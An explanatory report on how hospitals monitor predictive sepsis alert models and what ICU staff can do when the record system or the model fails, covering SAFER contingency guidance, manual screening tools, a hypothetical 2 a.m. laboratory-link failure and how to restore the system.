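The share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% a year later, while the share that checked at least one hardly changed. Nong's figures closely match the 2023 shares for "all or most models", so the difference between Nong's 61% and the later 82%, which counts hospitals that checked at least one model, is not a one-year rise in accuracy checks.

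These figures probably overstate how closely hospitals watch their sepsis alerts. Only about half of the hospitals replied in 2024, usually through a chief information officer or someone similar, and 18% of those using predictive AI did not know whether they monitored it after launch. The questions covered all predictive models, including those for scheduling and billing. A hospital that reviewed one model once a year could truthfully report that it monitored AI, even if nobody would notice if its sepsis alerts stopped overnight.

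Responsibility for evaluating predictive AI is also often shared. In 2024, 74% of hospitals said that more than one group was accountable for it. A special committee was the most common (66%) and IT staff were the least common (41%), although IT staff are best placed to notice that the system's heartbeat signal has stopped. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that committees and pre-launch validation studies are now nearly universal, but it is less clear who checks for drift 18 months later.

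Smaller hospitals may find these checks hardest to staff. The SAFER guide advises small organisations to "wait for better evidence" on AI, but 59% of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds were already using predictive AI in 2024. A small hospital already using it could start with the heartbeat, the input checks and a test patient, and ask its vendor to measure accuracy. Those first three checks need no data scientist once someone has set them up.

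A hospital that earns the Joint Commission's voluntary certification in the responsible use of AI still has to test its own sepsis alert. The certification assesses a hospital's processes and does not validate individual products, as Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* explains. Its standards cover five areas, including monitoring. The Joint Commission began offering the certification on 1 June 2026, and Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey announced in July that it was the first health system to earn it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *15 Joint Commission moves in 2026* (2026).

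## What should staff do when the system is down or unreliable?

When sepsis alerts fail, staff need a fallback procedure for finding patients with sepsis until the alerts work again. The right procedure depends on what has failed.

| | Whole record system down | Sepsis model down | Model running but not trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff lose | Results, notes, electronic orders and alerts | Scores and alerts | Any reason to rely on a score |
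| What they still have | Bedside monitors, paper and perhaps a read-only copy of the record | The full record | The full record, and some correct alerts |
| Main danger | Treating patients without their results or history | Mistaking silence for good news | Trusting a low score based on bad data |
| First step | Switch to paper and print recent results | Screen by hand, using the record | Hide the scores and screen by hand |

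Full outages are common enough to plan for. *Performability Evaluation of Load Balancing and Fail-over Strategies for Medical Information Systems* cites a busy urban emergency department that had 12 in 20 months, averaging nearly five hours each. During such an outage, sepsis screening is only one of many tasks, and staff first need each patient's recent results and drug list.

Staff face a harder choice when the model is running on bad data. If laboratory results stop arriving, an alert based on falling blood pressure may still be correct, so hiding the scores will lose some true alerts. But the hospital chose its alert threshold for scores that include blood results, and it probably does not know how many cases the model would catch without them. It is safer to hide the scores and check every patient. Slow drift is less urgent, so the hospital can organise manual screening in daytime hours,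 then switch the model off. If a hospital pauses the system because of too many alerts, as Michigan did in 2020, the unit needs the same fallback as in a breakdown.

### What the SAFER guide recommends

The main official guidance for American hospitals is ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), which covers the loss of all or part of an electronic record. It recommends that a hospital have:

- a written policy on when to declare an outage, who leads the clinical and technical response, and how often staff receive updates, with a paper copy in every unit
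- enough paper forms in each patient care area for at least eight hours
- a read-only copy of the record, ideally updated at least hourly, from which staff can print
- a way to reach staff that does not use the same computers as the record, such as a mobile phone call tree
- an unannounced drill at least once a year, and a short reference card for staff
- an in-depth review of any unexpected outage that lasts more than 24 hours.

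ONC labels most of the guide's main practices "required", meaning they are already mandatory under a federal rule or as a condition of taking part in a federal programme. Details such as the eight hours of forms are advice on how to carry out a practice. Completing the guide does not prove that a hospital complies with the law. According to ONC's *SAFER Guides* (2025), Medicare's hospital reporting programme also includes a measure based on the guides.

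An eight-hour supply of paper forms would have covered the average outage in the urban emergency department, but not a major cyberattack. *A resilient workforce*, a study of the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, reports that backup systems held basic patient data from only the previous 7 to 15 days, and that these data soon went out of date. Some staff also lost their laboratory system. In an outage like that, an ICU needs a way to print more forms and carry results by hand for weeks.

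The guide has no instructions for sepsis alerts. Hospitals have to adapt its advice on record outages to the loss of a single model.

### The fallback in order

The sequence below does that. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the last column gives the basis for each step.

| Step | What staff do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare the status | A named clinician decides that the scores are unavailable or unreliable and records the time. | ONC guidance on record outages |
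| 2. Tell every unit | Each charge nurse receives a phone call or page. | ONC guidance on record outages |
| 3. Replace the score | The screen shows "Not available since 02:00". | Proposed; ONC recommends telling users when a link between systems fails |
| 4. Screen by hand | Nurses check every patient, starting with the least stable. | Researchers have studied it as a routine, not as a fallback |
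| 5. Assign responsibility | A named nurse screens each patient, and a named doctor sees those who screen positive. | Proposed |
| 6. Set the next review | The notice gives the time when someone will reassess the situation. | Proposed; ONC recommends deciding how often to send updates |

The third step matters because staff can mistake a blank space for a low score, or an old score for a current one. The message should also give the time the score went missing, so that a doctor who checked it at midnight knows whether she can rely on what she saw. Stating the time of the next review keeps a temporary arrangement from lapsing unnoticed at a shift change.

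Reports of real outages suggest that an ICU can switch to paper if it has prepared. *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) describes an unplanned eight-hour failure of the ICU record system at King's College Hospital in London. Under the unit's plan, staff could open an offline chart on any networked computer, or print it from designated backup computers if the network failed. They moved to paper, kept the service running and returned to the electronic record in a controlled way. But it took longer to work out whether the network or the server was at fault because the network was failing in patches and the hospital had no general plan.

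Planned shutdowns are easier to manage. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that shut down its system for 90 minutes from 2 a.m. Staff sent 22 orders through a substitute program, including three from the ICU, and orders took an average of 19 minutes to complete. The hospital had warned every department and chosen a quiet hour, so an unexpected failure would probably cause longer delays. Neither report measured how quickly staff recognised sepsis.

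### Which manual screen suits an ICU?

The current SCCM guidelines strongly recommend NEWS, its successor NEWS2, the similar Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) or SIRS over qSOFA as a single screening tool for acutely ill hospital patients. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that qSOFA misses too many cases. In a study of 221,429 ambulance records, NEWS2 caught 73% of sepsis cases and qSOFA caught 23%, but only 6.5% of the patients whom NEWS2 flagged had sepsis. Prescott and colleagues conclude that no ideal screening tool exists and leave the role of AI in screening to future research.

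The table compares the tools outside and inside intensive care. The figures for outside the ICU come from a meta-analysis, *National Early Warning Score Does Not Accurately Predict Mortality*, and measure how well each score predicted death in patients with an infection. The ICU figures come from a study of surgical patients at a German university hospital, *Comparison of qSOFA score, SOFA score, and SIRS criteria* (Koch, Edinger and colleagues, 2020), and measure how well each score identified suspected infection. Because the outcomes differ, readers can use the table to compare tools within each setting, but not to compare the settings.

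| Tool | Laboratory results needed | Outside the ICU: sensitivity, specificity | Surgical ICU: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS | None | 71%, 60% | Not tested |
| SIRS | White cell count | 85%, 25% | 93%, 32% |
| qSOFA | None | 48%, 80% | 81%, 51% |
| Daily rise of 2 in SOFA | Platelets, bilirubin, creatinine | Not tested | 33%, 97% |

In Koch and colleagues' ICU study, SIRS and qSOFA flagged most patients with a suspected infection, but also many without one. A rise in SOFA produced few false positives but missed two-thirds of the suspected infections. The study counted an infection as suspected when doctors started broad-spectrum antibiotics, so it partly measured how well each score matched the doctors' judgment. Koch and colleagues concluded that none of the scores was good enough.

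Suppose 3 of the 20 patients in an ICU have a new infection. At the rates in the table, SIRS would flag about 14 of the 20, qSOFA about 11, and a rise in SOFA one or two. A single round of checks might flag fewer, because patients in the study had more than one chance to reach the threshold.

Klonis and Ganguly (2017), in *Comparing criteria and scoring systems in ICU sepsis referrals*, found a similar problem at an English hospital. Of 214 patients admitted to its ICU over three months, 81% had at least two SIRS signs, but doctors had admitted only 15% because of sepsis. So at most one in five patients with a positive SIRS screen had been admitted for sepsis.

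NEWS2 has the same weakness, because a sedated patient on a ventilator scores 3 points for not being alert and 2 for receiving oxygen, which already adds up to 5, the usual trigger for an urgent review. Nurses can calculate the total in a minute or two from vital signs they already record, but it is of little use if nearly every patient reaches the trigger.

A scheduled bedside review suits an ICU better because nurses look for what has changed. *Evaluation of antibiotic escalation in response to nurse-driven inpatient sepsis screen* describes one that the outgoing and incoming nurses complete together for every patient at 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. The screen is positive only if the nurse suspects an infection, the patient has had at least two SIRS signs in the past 12 hours, and at least one organ shows a problem that long-term illness or drugs do not explain. A sedated patient's drowsiness, for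 example, would not count. If the screen is positive, the nurse notifies the doctor, takes blood cultures and measures lactate, but needs an order to give antibiotics.

This screen depends on the nurse's suspicion, so it could miss the patients an alert would have helped most. An ICU could reduce that risk by having staff also call a doctor for any unexplained rise in a patient's need for oxygen or vasopressors.

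The evidence for manual sepsis screening is weak. Hechtman, Garamani and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients*, found 17 studies, of which only three covered ICUs alone. Fifteen of the 17 compared care before and after a hospital introduced screening, so other changes could explain their results. Two of the ICU studies reported the share of positive screens that were correct, which was 29% in one and 80% in the other, so another unit can't tell from them what to expect.

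In the closest test of paper as a substitute, nurses in an American surgical ICU screened patients every four hours, first on paper and then on a computer. Hechtman and colleagues report no significant difference in deaths or time to antibiotics. With only 184 patients, the study could have missed an important difference. Nurses did the screening in both periods, so the study did not compare paper with an automatic alert.

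### An invented case: the laboratory link fails at 2 a.m.

In this hypothetical 20-bed ICU, ten nurses are each caring for two patients, and one doctor is on duty.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The link from the laboratory fails. The model keeps scoring all 20 patients using old results, so its heartbeat signal looks normal. |
| 02:40 | The laboratory measures a lactate of 3.9 mmol/L in a woman on a ventilator. The result never reaches her record, and her sepsis score stays at 28, below the threshold of 35. |
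| 05:00 | An automatic check finds that the unit has had no results for three hours. It warns the charge nurse and the on-call engineer. |
| 05:05 | The laboratory confirms by phone that its machines are working. The senior clinician on call declares the scores unreliable. |
| 05:10 | A call tree reaches every unit that uses the link. Screens change to "Not available since 02:00", and the notice sets a review for 07:00. |
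| 05:15 | Each nurse screens her two patients, using results that the laboratory reads out by phone. |
| 05:25 | Five patients screen positive. The doctor goes first to the woman with the raised lactate, whose blood pressure is falling. |
| 05:40 | The doctor orders cultures and antibiotics for her, then moves on to the other four. |
| 06:25 | The doctor has examined all five. Two are receiving treatment for sepsis, one is having tests, and two have other explanations. |
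| 07:00 | The nurses repeat the screen together at handover. The senior clinician extends the fallback until 09:00. |

The woman's treatment meets the guideline if she receives antibiotics by 06:25, within an hour of staff recognising possible shock. But her lactate had been high for nearly three hours by then. Laboratories usually phone the unit about dangerous results, although a lactate of 3.9 might fall just below the limit for a call. A nurse waiting for that result could also have discovered the fault by 3 a.m. if she had known to report a missing result.

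A shorter time limit for the automatic check would have helped, but an ICU may well go an hour at night without new results. The hospital could instead apply the check to results from all its units combined. A large laboratory reports results every few minutes, so even 15 minutes without one would suggest a fault.

At handover, the outgoing charge nurse should tell the incoming one when the scores stopped, which patients screened positive, what results are outstanding, which doctor is responsible for them and when the next review is due. Based on the assumed times, the failure will have taken about five and a half hours of staff time by then.

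| Task | Staff time |
|---|---|
| Charge nurse's calls and notices | 30 minutes |
| Results by phone for 12 patients, 2 minutes each | 24 minutes |
| First screen of 20 patients, 5 minutes each | 100 minutes |
| Doctor's examination of 5 patients, 12 minutes each | 60 minutes |
| Second screen of 20 patients, 3 minutes each for two nurses | 120 minutes |
| **Total** | **334 minutes** |

The first screen takes each nurse ten minutes, so the doctor is the bottleneck. If the unit had used SIRS alone and 14 patients had screened positive, the examinations would have taken nearly three hours. If one doctor can't finish the list within the hour, a second should come in, perhaps from home or another unit.

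### Bringing the system back

If the engineer repairs the link at 8 a.m., six hours of results may arrive at once, or some may never arrive. ONC warns that restarting a link badly can lose or corrupt data in transit without notifying users. The engineer should therefore compare the number of results the laboratory sent with the number that reached the record.

Every late result should show the time when staff took the blood. If a lactate sample taken at 02:30 is recorded as 08:00, it will look new, and a model such as COMPOSER, which gives more weight to recent values, will give it too much weight.

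In this case, the nurses had entered vital signs as usual. After a full outage of the same length, staff caring for 20 patients with hourly observations would have 120 sets to enter, which would take four hours at two minutes each. ONC recommends entering information such as orders as coded data and scanning the rest. Vital signs also need to be coded for a sepsis model, because most models cannot read a scanned sheet. Hospital staff interviewed for *Understanding Antecedents of Nurses' and Physicians' Workaround Behavior Regarding Hospital Information Systems* described doing this work after their regular shifts. A hospital should bring in extra staff for it, since tired nurses copying numbers will make mistakes that the model then uses.

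When the system comes back, the model should first rescore the patients with its alerts hidden. If it recalculated every score missed during a six-hour outage, at four an hour for each of 20 patients, it would produce 480 scores. Five patients who had been above the threshold throughout could trigger 120 alerts, nearly all out of date. The system should send at most one alert per patient, based on the current score, and none for patients whom a doctor has just assessed for sepsis unless they have since deteriorated.

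The recalculated scores can still help staff find patients they missed. If a patient's score passed the threshold during the gap but her manual screen was negative, a doctor should examine her again. The list of patients to check must include those who left the ICU during the night, because their new staff may not know that their last scores were wrong. The unit should also review any deaths during the gap.

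The engineer can confirm that the link is working, but the senior clinician who suspended the scores should decide when staff can use them again. She needs evidence that:

- the fictitious test patients receive the expected scores
- results for a sample of real patients, perhaps ten, match in the laboratory system and the record
- the unit has recent values for every important blood test
- no patient's new score is plainly at odds with her condition.

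After the link is restored, nurses should continue screening by hand until the next shift change in case it fails again. All units then need to be told that the scores are back and from what time they are reliable. ONC recommends sending such a message after an outage of the electronic health record.

The six-hour failure is too short to qualify for the in-depth review that ONC recommends. An ICU should still do one if any patient was treated late, because the length of a failure is a poor guide to the harm it caused.

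### Can staff still screen by hand?

ONC warns that many organisations probably have employees who do not know how to use paper records. Its guide gives no results from drills, and none of the outage reports described here tested whether nurses could still detect sepsis without software.

Manual screening may be an unreliable fallback, since staff don't always complete it even when it is routine. Hechtman and colleagues report that, across studies, staff screened between 33% and 92.5% of eligible patients. In the ward study with the 92.5% rate, nurses activated the sepsis alert after only 33% of positive screens. Screening was part of these nurses' normal work, so nurses who first use the procedure during an outage at 5 a.m. might do worse. Nurses can also add up scores incorrectly. One nurse in England left the points for oxygen out of a NEWS2 total.

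A yearly drill gives each nurse little practice. A nurse who works three 12-hour shifts a week is on duty 21% of the time, so if the hospital holds one short drill a year at a random hour, she will take part about once every five years. She would get more practice from real outages in a department like the urban one described earlier, where about two a year would happen during her shifts. But if the sepsis model fails while the rest of the record keeps working, she gets no practice in screening by hand unless someone declares the fault.

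Regular screening would keep nurses in practice. Doing the three-minute joint screen at both daily handovers would take the ICU in the example four hours of staff time a day. Doing it only once a week at each handover would take about 35 minutes a day on average, and would also show whether nurses find patients the model has missed.

A useful drill would test whether staff can identify patients with sepsis, as well as whether they can find the forms. The hospital could hide the sepsis scores in a training copy of the record and give nurses ten past cases, three of them with sepsis. Observers would record how long each screening took, how many septic patients the nurses missed and whether a doctor heard about every positive result. Running the drill both day and night would show whether the unit has enough doctors to respond.
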